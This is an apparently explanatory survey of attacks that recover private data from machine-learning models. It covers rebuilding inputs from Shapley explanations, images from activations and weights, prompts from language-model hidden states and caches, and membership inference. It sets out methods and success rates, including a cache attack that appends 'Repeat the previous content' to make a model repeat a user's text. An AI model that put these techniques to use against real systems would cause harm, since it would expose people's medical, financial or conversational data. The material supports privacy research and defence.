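# Interpretability tools that reconstruct inputs, and the privacy of training data

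## What can be reconstructed, and whose data it is

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs, usually by examining the numbers inside the model. Some interpretability tools use those numbers to reconstruct the picture, text or table row that produced them. Auditors, who check models for faults and hidden aims, want these tools because a model's outputs can omit important information. Privacy researchers study nearly the same process as a form of attack, because a reconstructed table row may be someone's medical history.

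Natural language autoencoders, an auditing tool from the AI company Anthropic, turn a language model's internal state into a description in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports their use on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model's internal state represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this lead and found malformed training data that paired English translations of prompts with responses still in the original language. The tool can also reveal a user's traits, such as gender or occupation, when they can be inferred from the context. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company has also run it on real conversations from users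 who had opted in to having their data used for training.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), which studies a related family of tools, describes a risk to training data in which someone could use a tool for finding hidden objectives on a model fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset) on private data. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between explaining a model and protecting both the people whose data trained it and the people whose data goes into its queries. Which group a tool exposes depends on which numbers it reads.

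### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The *weights* are numbers in that arithmetic that are set during training and usually stay the same afterwards for every user. *Activations*, also called hidden states, are the intermediate numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input. A language model computes a list of them for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A *gradient* gives, for each weight, the rate at which the model's error on some set of examples would change if that weight increased slightly.

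The training rule ties the three together. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give its standard form, which in simplified notation is

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \sum_{r \in B} \nabla L(r, W_t)$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $B$ for a small batch of training records, $L(r, W_t)$ for the model's error on one record $r$, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of that error, and $\eta$ for a small step size. Each step subtracts one batch's gradient, so the final weights equal the starting weights minus the sum of all the batch gradients.

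A training gradient depends on the few records in its batch and on the weights at that point in training. The finished weights depend on all the training records, with each record's contribution summed with a vast number of others. Activations depend on the current input and the weights, so one would expect them to reveal that input far more readily than the weights reveal any single training record. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) supports this expectation for language models with a proof that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states.

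Activations depend on the weights as well as the input, so a tool that reads activations can also pick up traces of training. In the case of the Russian answers, the activations on an English prompt reflected a habit the model had learned from bad training pairs. The tool gave only a lead, though, and the researchers found the pairs by looking through the training data, which an outsider would not have.

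### Query records, training records and the attacks on them

A *query record* is the input a model is processing now, such as a user's prompt or a patient's chart. A *training record* is one example from the data that trained or fine-tuned the model. One person can supply both, but the two need separate treatment because an attack on training records can only affect people in the training set, while an attack on query records can affect anyone who uses the system. For this reason, Allana and colleagues consider inferring sensitive attributes from explanations a threat to all active users.

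*Inversion* means recovering an input from something computed from it, such as an activation, a gradient or an explanation. The literature uses the word loosely, so readers have to check whether the input is a query record or a training record. Carlini and colleagues use "model inversion" only for attacks that recover aggregate details of a class in the training data, rather than any one person's data.

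*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Even if the attacker already holds the record, its membership can reveal something private. If the training set consists of one clinic's patients, for example, the attacker learns that the person was a patient there.

*Data extraction* means getting a model to yield training records that the attacker did not already have. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of critical survey), describe reconstructing training data as a search problem and membership inference as a decision problem. An attacker with a perfect membership test could in principle try every possible record, but even a colour thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has $256^{3072}$ possible versions, too many to try. Membership tests still help with extraction when an attacker has another source of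 plausible candidates and only needs to sort them.

Attackers with *black-box access* see only a model's inputs and outputs, while those with *white-box access* also see its weights, activations and gradients. In another *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, and object that these two categories are too coarse. A service can keep its weights secret and still return a gradient with every answer. They cite an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which an attacker copied a small image classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries using ordinary labels. Oksuz and colleagues also distinguish five ways of obtaining an explanation, including getting a report that the service made for somebody else.

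### A query record rebuilt from its explanation

That last route gives the simplest worked example of leakage. Many services explain a decision with *Shapley values*, which were developed in cooperative game theory to divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the input features (age, income and so on) and the payoff is the model's output. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when its actual value becomes known, averaged over the different sets of other features that might already be known.

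Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula for a linear model, one that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the features are statistically independent, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j])$$

or the weight times the distance between the feature and its average. The reason is short. In a linear model, moving age from its average to its actual value shifts the output by the same amount whatever the other features are, so the averaging has nothing to average.

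Suppose the weight on age is 2, the average age is 40, and a customer's report shows a Shapley value of 30 for age. Then the customer is $40 + 30/2 = 55$ years old. An attacker who doesn't know the weight or the average can work out both by submitting two invented customers, aged 30 and 50. Their Shapley values for age would be −20 and 20, and the line through those two points gives the weight and the average. The calculation works whether or not the 55-year-old was in the training set.

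*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula assuming that features are independent, and derives a different expression without that assumption. If older customers also tend to earn more, the value for age includes part of the effect of income, and an attacker has to solve for several features together.

Real models are rarely linear, and commercial services only estimate Shapley values. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested whether inversion still works under these conditions. In their scenario, a third party obtains a loan applicant's report, which lists Shapley values but not the features themselves. This attacker has already sent its own records to the same service and trained a small neural network to map the resulting reports back to the records, so it runs the applicant's report through that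 network. They also tested a weaker attacker that has no realistic records to send. It submits random inputs and estimates each feature by averaging that feature's values across the inputs whose Shapley values for it are close to the applicant's. If those values vary too widely, it makes no estimate for that feature.

The researchers attacked explanation tools from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM, using six public datasets that included census, credit-card and hospital records. They used their own models and ran IBM's package on their own machine, so they could reconstruct inputs from the reports of commercial explanation software without using any customer's data. With 100 queries, the attacker with realistic records came within 10% of the true values on average. The weaker attacker recovered roughly 30% of the features or more, with an average deviation of 14%. None of the attacked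 records were used in training, which rules out memorization as the cause.

The averages combine very different errors for different features. The attack is most accurate on the features that most influence the output, which are the ones an explanation is meant to identify. In the linear formula, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the Shapley value becomes an error of $\varepsilon / w_j$ in the feature, so features with large weights are recovered more accurately than features with small weights. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks. On the credit-card data, where every feature runs from 0 to 1, the attack's error was 0.064 for a feature that correlated strongly with the output (0.87) and 0.281 for one with almost no correlation (0.06).

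They also give an argument for why some leakage is unavoidable. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of a feature's Shapley value across people and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the estimation noise, then, with both roughly Gaussian, the report carries

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

bits of information about the feature. This reaches zero only when the report is all noise. The result says nothing about how much leakage a *useful* explanation needs, and two bits (a variance ratio of 16) would be a poor guide to anyone's exact age.

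Defences designed to protect training data do not prevent this leak. Dropout, a training technique that discourages memorization, made the attacks more accurate in most of the settings tested, apparently because it smooths the model, making the map from features to Shapley values easier to invert. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one training record can change a training procedure's output, but it does not cover a new user's query, as Oksuz and colleagues point out.

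### What the explanation adds

An attack that uses an explanation may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. The prediction may already give the record away, or the attacker may simply have a better algorithm than earlier attackers had. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define *marginal leakage* as a difference:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

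$A$ is the attack, and $M$ is any measure of its success for which higher is better. If $M$ measures error instead, the sign flips. The attacker sees the model's output $o$, has background knowledge $K$ and may make $Q$ queries. The two terms differ only in the explanation $e$. The same subtraction works with an activation or a gradient in place of $e$, and it is the standard of comparison for each case that follows.

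In the linear example the difference is large. A prediction for someone with 14 features gives one equation in 14 unknowns, while a full Shapley report gives 14 equations. The experimental evidence is less clear. On the census data, Luo and colleagues report an average error of 0.077 for their attack on a neural network, against 0.193 for guesses drawn from the same population. They did not run the comparison the formula requires, with an attacker who has the same records but only the prediction. Another of their tests partly makes up for this. When the explanations came from LIME, a rival method, the same attack had an error of 0.188, hardly better than guessing. The attack therefore does seem to use information in the Shapley values, but how much of that information the prediction alone would have provided remains unmeasured. Such gaps are common, and Oksuz and colleagues find that many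 studies change the optimizer, the query strategy or the architecture along with the explanation.

Auditors also need to know how much a tool adds to what they could learn without it. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability tools, has an agent predict a model's decisions from ten query–response pairs, with or without readings from the model's internals. When the model's stated explanations were faithful, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method. Internal access helped only when the reading isolated the features that drove the decision. There is no reason to expect a tool's added value to be the same for an auditor and an attacker.

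### Measuring membership inference

Whether a membership inference attack looks dangerous can depend on the choice of metric $M$. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but A exposes some people with certainty, while B is practically useless.

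They recommend measuring an attack by its *true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate*, which is the share of real members it identifies when it may wrongly flag only, say, 1% or 0.1% of non-members. An attack that beats chance on overall accuracy can still fail on this measure. One simple attack, which guesses "member" whenever the model's error on a record is small, reached 60% accuracy on an image classifier, where random guessing gives 50%. But among the 1% of images with the smallest error, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members at all.

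Stronger attacks do identify some members of the training set. On one dataset of web text, *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a true-positive rate of 19.8% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 9.4% for the best earlier method. For the people whose data is tested, the reliability of a positive result depends on how many of the candidates are members. If half of 10,000 candidates are members, the attack flags about 990 correctly and 50 wrongly. If only 100 are members, it flags about 20 correctly and 99 wrongly, so about five in six flags are wrong.

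## Images rebuilt from network features and from trained weights

The attack on Shapley values reconstructs a record from its explanation. By 2014, computer-vision researchers were reconstructing images from a network's activations to find out how much of a picture remains at each layer. Later work used a classifier's weights to recover photographs it had been trained on. This is harder, and researchers still disagree about its limits.

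### Features turned back into pictures

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They ran a photograph $x_0$ through it, kept only the activations $\Phi_0 = \Phi(x_0)$ at one layer, and searched for an image that would produce the same activations:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

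The fraction measures how far the candidate's activations are from the saved ones. The term $R(x)$ penalises unnatural images, here those with pixel values outside the normal range or abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent, much as training adjusts weights, so it needs white-box access.

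The penalty matters because many different images produce nearly the same activations. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened it, the search still matched the activations very accurately, but the results barely looked like natural images. The reconstruction is therefore based partly on evidence about the original photograph and partly on assumptions about what photographs usually look like.

They inverted every layer for 100 photographs from outside the training set, so these were query records. Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost identical to the originals. The later convolutional layers, which look for local patterns across the image, still produced faithful photographs, though increasingly fuzzy ones. The layers after those combine information from the whole image, and their reconstructions contained the right parts in the wrong arrangement. For example, one flamingo became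 several, at different positions and sizes. The error figures measure the mismatch in activations, not pixels, so a low error doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction. The final layer had the lowest error, 8.5%, but its pictures were among the worst.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a second network, a decoder, which they trained to predict a picture from its activations. A decoder that minimises squared pixel error learns to output the average of all the images that fit:

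$$\hat{f}(\Phi_0) = E[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = \Phi_0\,]$$

The decoder's output is an average of the images that match a given set of activations, so it is blurred where those images disagree. Any detail that stays sharp is therefore one the activations determine. The decoder recovered colour and rough position even from the final layer, whereas the earlier search had lost both. It was also faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

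In one experiment, they took a photograph of a red apple, made green and blue versions, and found that they could recover the colour from the class probabilities, which are the model's ordinary output. Most of the information was in the tiny probabilities of the unlikely classes and very little in the top five. A service that returns all 1,000 probabilities therefore reveals part of the input image, even to someone with no access to the model's internals. Access to the middle layers reveals finer detail, since pixel error in the reconstructions roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the layer after it.

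A decoder can also add details that its input doesn't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained other decoders on older, hand-designed image descriptors that contain no colour information. These decoders usually coloured sky and grass correctly, left some areas grey, and occasionally used the wrong colour. They had learned what photographs tend to look like, so a plausible detail in a reconstruction may come from that learning rather than from the features being decoded.

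### A face for a name

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used nearly the same optimisation to attack face recognition. Their attacker knows a person's name and can query a system that returns its confidence in each name. The attacker searches for the image that maximises the system's confidence in that person's name. Because the search does not try to match the activations of any photograph, anything recognisable in the result comes from training.

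For the simplest of the three models, crowdworkers who saw the recovered image picked the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time, and the most skilled workers did so nearly 95% of the time. Results for the other two models were worse, but still far better than guessing. Rounding the models' confidence scores greatly weakened the attack.

The recovered face resembles the person without being a photograph from the training set. The simplest model shows why. It multiplies the pixels by one list of weights per name, and if those weights start at zero, the training rule makes the list for name $c$ a weighted sum of training photographs:

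$$w_c = \sum_r a_r x_r$$

Here $x_r$ is a photograph, and $a_r$ is positive if it shows person $c$ and negative if it shows someone else. To raise the confidence in $c$, the search adds $w_c$ to the image and subtracts a mixture of all the names' weights. The result is a blend of that person's photographs, with other people's features subtracted. The blend looks like someone only because every photograph under one name shows the same face, whereas a class such as "animals" has no common face to recover.

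Later attacks produced sharper pictures by searching only among the outputs of an image generator. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) trained its generator on public images and improved identification accuracy by about 75% over earlier work. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) tests attacks that still use this method and aims to show their limits even when the generator was trained on the classifier's own private data. The generator makes the faces more realistic, but it can fill in plausible details from its training, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders did when they coloured in grass, so realism is weak evidence that a detail belongs to the victim.

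Fredrikson and colleagues also tried to infer individual survey answers from decision trees, which classify people through a series of simple questions. Here, access to the model's internals clearly helped. An earlier black-box attack on these models wrongly concluded in almost 60% of cases that a respondent had watched pornography in the past year. But the hosting service also published how many training records had followed each branch. A new attack that used these counts produced no false positives on two published trees when the target was in the training data, though it was much less precise for other people. The algorithm changed along with the access, so the comparison doesn't isolate the extra leakage from the counts. Still, a publisher might include such counts to make a model more transparent.

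### Training photographs recovered from weights

Training leaves a sum of gradients in the weights, and each gradient depends on the weights at a moment in training that the attacker never saw. Recovering single photographs from this sum therefore seems infeasible in general, but Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, found a case where the sum simplifies.

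Take a classifier with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Its output $\Phi(\theta; x)$ depends on the weights $\theta$ and the image $x$, and the sign of the output is the answer. Suppose training continues long after the classifier gets every training image right. With the usual error function, an image's pull on the weights shrinks roughly exponentially as the image moves further onto the correct side. Late in training, nearly all the pull comes from the images closest to the boundary between the classes, which are said to lie on the margin. The weights keep growing in the direction that these images set, until the early gradients hardly count. For certain networks, earlier theorems show that the weights approach the following condition, up to scale:

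$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \, y_i \, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is zero for every image that is not on the margin. All the gradients are now taken at the final weights, which the attacker has, so only the images and their coefficients are unknown.

Haim and colleagues started with candidate images of random noise and adjusted them all at once to make the two sides of the equation as close as possible. Their network had about 4.07 million weights, each of which supplies one equation. To recover 500 training images, they used 1,000 candidates, because an attacker would not know the true number. Each candidate has 3,072 pixel values and one coefficient, giving about 3.07 million unknowns in total. They also penalised negative coefficients and pixel values outside the normal range.

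The method recovered dozens of noisy but clearly recognisable training images from two classifiers, one that separates animals from vehicles and one that separates odd digits from even ones. When the researchers instead maximised the output of the same models, as in the attack on faces, they got blurry shapes typical of each class. In a toy problem with 20 training points on a circle, the method recovered all 20 from the weights, while maximising the output recovered 7.

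The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. These images are the hardest for the classifier to separate, so an unusual picture is probably more exposed to reconstruction than a typical one.

The reconstructions were done under narrow conditions: thumbnail images, small fully connected networks, and a million passes over the training data, with very small starting weights in the first layer. Reconstruction was harder with larger training sets and with convolutional networks. The researchers also used the actual training images to choose the best results from about 100,000 candidates, which a real attacker could not do.

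Later work relaxed several of these conditions. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes, to a more standard way of training, and to models trained on 5,000 images. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024), Oz, Yehudai and colleagues attacked a common way of building classifiers from little data. A developer uses a large public image model to turn each private image into an embedding (a list of 768 numbers), then trains a small classifier on the embeddings.

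Their attack combines the two kinds of inversion. It first recovers the training embeddings from the small classifier's weights, then inverts the public model to turn those embeddings into pictures. Solving for embeddings is far easier than solving for the images directly, since each image has 150,528 pixel values. They attacked classifiers trained on 100 photographs of food or wildlife. Most of these classifiers were over 95% accurate on new images, and many of the reconstructions clearly resembled particular training images.

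Oz and colleagues also found a way to choose candidates without the training set. Good reconstructions from different runs tend to be close together, so they grouped 25,000 candidates and inverted one from each of the 45 largest groups. This saved a lot of computing because each inversion took about half an hour. Reconstruction quality varied with the public model. For CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, they used an image generator for the inversion. The weaker CLIP results often showed the right kind of object but didn't match the particular photograph.

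### Telling a real training image from a plausible one

Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, showed that the search can easily return data the network was never trained on. They trained small classifiers on one part of an image collection and ran the reconstruction from three starting points. It stayed close to the true training images when it started from them, and ended in noise when it started from random noise. When it started from images in another part of the collection, which the classifier had never processed, it mostly returned those same images. The reconstructed data accounted for the weights well in all three cases. For the network with one hidden layer, the noise fitted the weights better than the true images did.

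Runkel and colleagues found similar problems with the method of Haim's group. It did recover training images when its random start was carefully tuned, but one of the five realistic reconstructions they singled out had no close match in the training set, and this could not be seen from the picture itself. They argue that such uncertainty preserves some privacy. It does make a reconstruction poor evidence that a photograph was in the training set, but it offers limited protection to people whose pictures are reconstructed correctly. The grouping method of Oz and colleagues may also reduce the uncertainty, since a false image that depends on one random start should be less likely to recur across many.

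Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that the equation alone doesn't determine the training images. In a two-layer network with ReLU activation, each hidden unit is either off or passes its input through unchanged. As long as the same units stay on, the gradient is a linear function of the image. One training image can then be split into two false ones on either side of it, or two real images merged into a blend, without changing the sum. If the training images leave some direction in pixel space unused, as handwritten digits do with their black borders, the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

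Prior knowledge narrows the choice. Refael and colleagues shifted all the training pixels by a secret amount, and the attack became less effective as the shift grew, until it failed completely. They suggest such shifts as a defence, though an attacker might be able to work out the shift from the model. They also conclude that longer training makes a network safer, while Haim and colleagues had found that it improved their reconstructions. The two results concern different attackers. Haim's attacker knew the normal range of pixel values, as does practically anyone attacking an ordinary image classifier, so it would be unwise to rely on long training as protection.

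*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers the extreme case in which the attacker knows every training record except one. For simple models such as logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the missing record with a formula. The gradients of all the records cancel out at the end of training, so the attacker can subtract the known ones and solve for the missing one. Few real attackers know this much, but the result shows that the weights can hold enough information to determine a single record.

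*On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) argues that an attack's ability to recover training images depends on the model as well as the attacker. If training uses only a summary of the data, no attack can recover more than that summary. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out some cases for two-layer networks. With linear units, the equation determines only one weighted sum of the training images. With units that raise their input to the third power or higher, it can determine every margin image exactly, because the splitting trick no longer works. However, the proof requires a wide network. For cubic units and images with $d$ pixel values, it needs at least $d(d+1)/2$ hidden units, or about 4.7 million for the thumbnails that Haim and colleagues used. No theorem yet explains why the attack worked as well as it did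 on their much smaller ReLU networks.

### Positions of active units

Feature inversion has improved too, and it needs none of these special training conditions. *TrustCLIP* (2026) develops a defence and tests it against an attacker that feeds CLIP's features into the image generator Stable Diffusion. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, August 2026) tests whether revealing fewer activations limits what such attackers learn. It covers systems in which a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server. To save bandwidth, the phone sends only the largest 5% of the activations, along with their positions.

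The researchers tested the positions and the values separately. In one test they sent the positions without values, and in another they kept the values but moved them to random positions, training a decoder for each case. The similarity score in the table is 1 for identical images, and the last column gives the share of reconstructed faces that a recognition system matched to the right person out of 211.

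| What the server receives | Similarity, everyday images | Faces matched |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.559 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, positions and values | 0.435 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 0.428 | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 0.145 | 1.1% |
| Random positions, no values | 0.142 | 0.6% |

Guessing would match 0.47% of faces. The positions alone did almost as well as positions and values together, even though the positions for one face fit into about 165 bytes. Some of these people appeared in other photographs in the decoder's training data, but the match rate was still 20.8% for people who did not. Dosovitskiy and Brox had seen a hint that the values add little in 2015, when they set every active unit in one layer of their classifier to the same value and the reconstructions hardly changed.

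An auditor could easily have missed the leak. Hoefler and colleagues also tried a search in the style of Mahendran and Vedaldi, which needs the model but no example images. On faces, the search scored 0.076 from the positions, while the decoder scored 0.751. The decoder does need example images, but 100 were enough for it to beat the search on everyday images.

This may matter for how researchers publish interpretability results. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites each activation of a language model as a short list of active features from a large dictionary, and researchers publish these lists to show what a model represents. Removing each feature's strength and leaving only its number in the dictionary may not anonymise the lists. If 64 of 65,536 features are active, the choice of which ones can carry up to about 730 bits, while picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes fewer than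 17.

That figure is the most the lists could hold, and real lists may carry much less information about the text. Hoefler and colleagues studied image networks and used the networks' own units, whereas an autoencoder's features are learned separately and may respond to meaning more than to exact wording. A direct test would train a decoder on the feature numbers alone and compare it with one that receives only the model's output.

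## Exact text recovered from hidden states

Text can be reconstructed exactly, whereas a reconstructed photograph is nearly always approximate because every pixel can be slightly wrong. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can check whether a guess at a token is right. Nikolaou and colleagues used this to recover prompts word for word from a language model's hidden states. They also proved that different prompts almost surely produce different states, which explains why exact recovery is possible.

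### Why different prompts give different states

Parts of a language model seem to discard information. Attention averages information from many tokens, and normalisation layers give the same output for inputs that differ only in scale. One might therefore expect some prompts to produce identical hidden states, so that an attacker who saw those states could not tell the prompts apart.

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, in which a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the state at the last token of prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. This state depends on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it. Suppose training starts from random weights and takes any finite number $T$ of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

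$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call a map with this property *injective*. The proof has three steps.

The first concerns a single pair of prompts, $s$ and $s'$. Let $h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$ be the squared distance between their states at weights $\theta$. The model combines functions such as polynomials and exponentials, so $h$ is *real-analytic*, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero, just as the polynomial $x^2 - 1$ is zero at only two points on the line. So finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states is enough to show that they share a state only on a set of weights with volume zero. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch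 off everything except that token's own embedding and position. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head, a component that moves information between positions, to copy the first differing token to the end.

The second step relies on the initial weights being drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, so they have zero probability of landing in a set of volume zero. There are finitely many prompts within the length limit, so this holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

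The third step rules out training moving the weights into the bad set. Outside another set of volume zero, a gradient-descent update can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume. The weights therefore follow a continuous distribution after every update, whatever records are in the batch.

A developer could deliberately build a model that gives different inputs the same hidden state, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. A more practical caveat is that the proof treats weights and states as real numbers with unlimited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out that computers store numbers with finite precision, and that the guarantee does not cover common training practices such as gradient clipping. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between states, and an attacker could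 not make use of two states that differ only in the thirtieth decimal place.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and computer code through several models and measured the distance between last-token states in about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions, defined as two states less than 0.000001 apart, at any layer they checked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. The closest pairs they inspected came from nearly identical snippets of code, which typically differed only in line breaks at the end.

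Another of their tests helps show what access to hidden states adds. They appended "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The model's next word was always "dog", but the last-token states were all distinct. Someone who saw only that word would learn nothing about the passage before it. The difference is smaller if a service returns the probability of every possible next token, because the model computes those probabilities directly from the final state. Earlier researchers had trained networks to recover prompts from such probabilities, though only approximately.

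### Finding the prompt one token at a time

The recovery algorithm, SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates), needs the model's weights and one layer's hidden states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues explain it with an example in which the vocabulary is the letters a, b and c, and the secret prompt is "a b".

The first state depends only on the first token. The attacker runs "a", "b" and "c" through the model separately and compares each result with the observed state. Only "a" matches. The second state depends on the first two tokens, and the attacker now knows the first, so it runs "a a", "a b" and "a c". Only "a b" matches, so the attacker has recovered the whole prompt.

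This takes at most six tests, while there are nine possible two-letter prompts. The saving grows rapidly with prompt length. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, SIPIT needs at most $T \times |V|$ tests, while the number of possible prompts is $|V|^T$. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million tests, out of about $10^{94}$ possible prompts.

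In practice SIPIT needs far fewer tries, because it uses a gradient to choose which token to test next instead of going in random order. It treats the unknown token's embedding as a list of adjustable numbers and shifts them to bring the resulting hidden state closer to the observed one. Then it tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to those numbers, and repeats.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes per prompt. An older gradient method, adapted from work on designing prompts, recovered none of them. SIPIT also recovered every 10-token prompt tested on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average. For Llama, that is about 270 of 128,000 tokens.

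### Noise, missing positions and hidden weights

SIPIT tolerates some error in the observed states. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce after the same prefix. If noise moves the observed state by less than $\Delta/2$, the true token still gives the closest match, so recovery is guaranteed. With more noise, the attack may still work, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

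Rounding the states is one source of such noise, because it can merge neighbouring states. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no collisions at 8 bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. This is consistent with the successful recovery from 4-bit models, since those models have rounded weights and their activations can still take finely graded values. Rounding the activations would still be a weak defence. Von Strauss counted collisions only at the last token, and an attacker with the states at earlier positions could often tell the two prompts apart.

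Needing a state at every position is a more serious restriction. With only the last state, an attacker can't confirm the first token before guessing the rest, so the step-by-step search is impossible. The theorem implies that the last state identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave the problem of finding it efficiently to future work.

On a real computer, a single hidden state cannot uniquely identify every long prompt. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, and choosing one token from the vocabulary takes about 17 bits. Possible prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber the possible states, so some of them must share a state. Most of those prompts are gibberish, so a single state could still identify ordinary long texts. Having a state at every position largely removes the problem, because each state only has to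 identify one more token.

Researchers have trained decoders to recover as much text as they can from a single vector. *Rep2Text* (2025) studies how much of a text one last-token state retains. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who estimates a hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B from a device's electromagnetic emissions. A decoder trained on 2.68 million pairs of prompts and states then turns the estimated state, a vector of 2,048 numbers, into text. The decoder is meant to recover the prompt's meaning, as natural language autoencoders are when they describe an activation, and is not guaranteed to reproduce the exact words.

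However, systems do store information for every position. While generating text, a language model caches vectors, called keys and values, for each token it has processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three attacks on a stolen cache. The first calculates the input directly from the cache and the known weights. The second runs candidate inputs through a local copy of the model and looks for a match, much as SIPIT does. The third appends an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the cached conversation, and the model repeats the user's text.

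An attacker who accepts approximate recovery may not need the model's weights. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider a dishonest safety auditor who can read a model's hidden states but not its weights. The auditor runs its own texts through the model, collects the hidden states, and trains a network to translate them back into text. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, this attack reached a token-matching score of 81.6, where 100 is a perfect match. A different attack, which uses the weights, scored 86.88 on a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, using states from the middle of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Dong and colleagues also tested four defences, including rounding and added noise, but none stopped the auditor's attack without badly damaging the model's usefulness.

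### A slower search and its errors

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant of SIPIT on GPT-2 Small. SIPIT tests a real token after every adjustment of the embedding. The variant keeps adjusting the embedding until the predicted state matches the observed one or the method runs out of steps, and only then tests the nearest real tokens.

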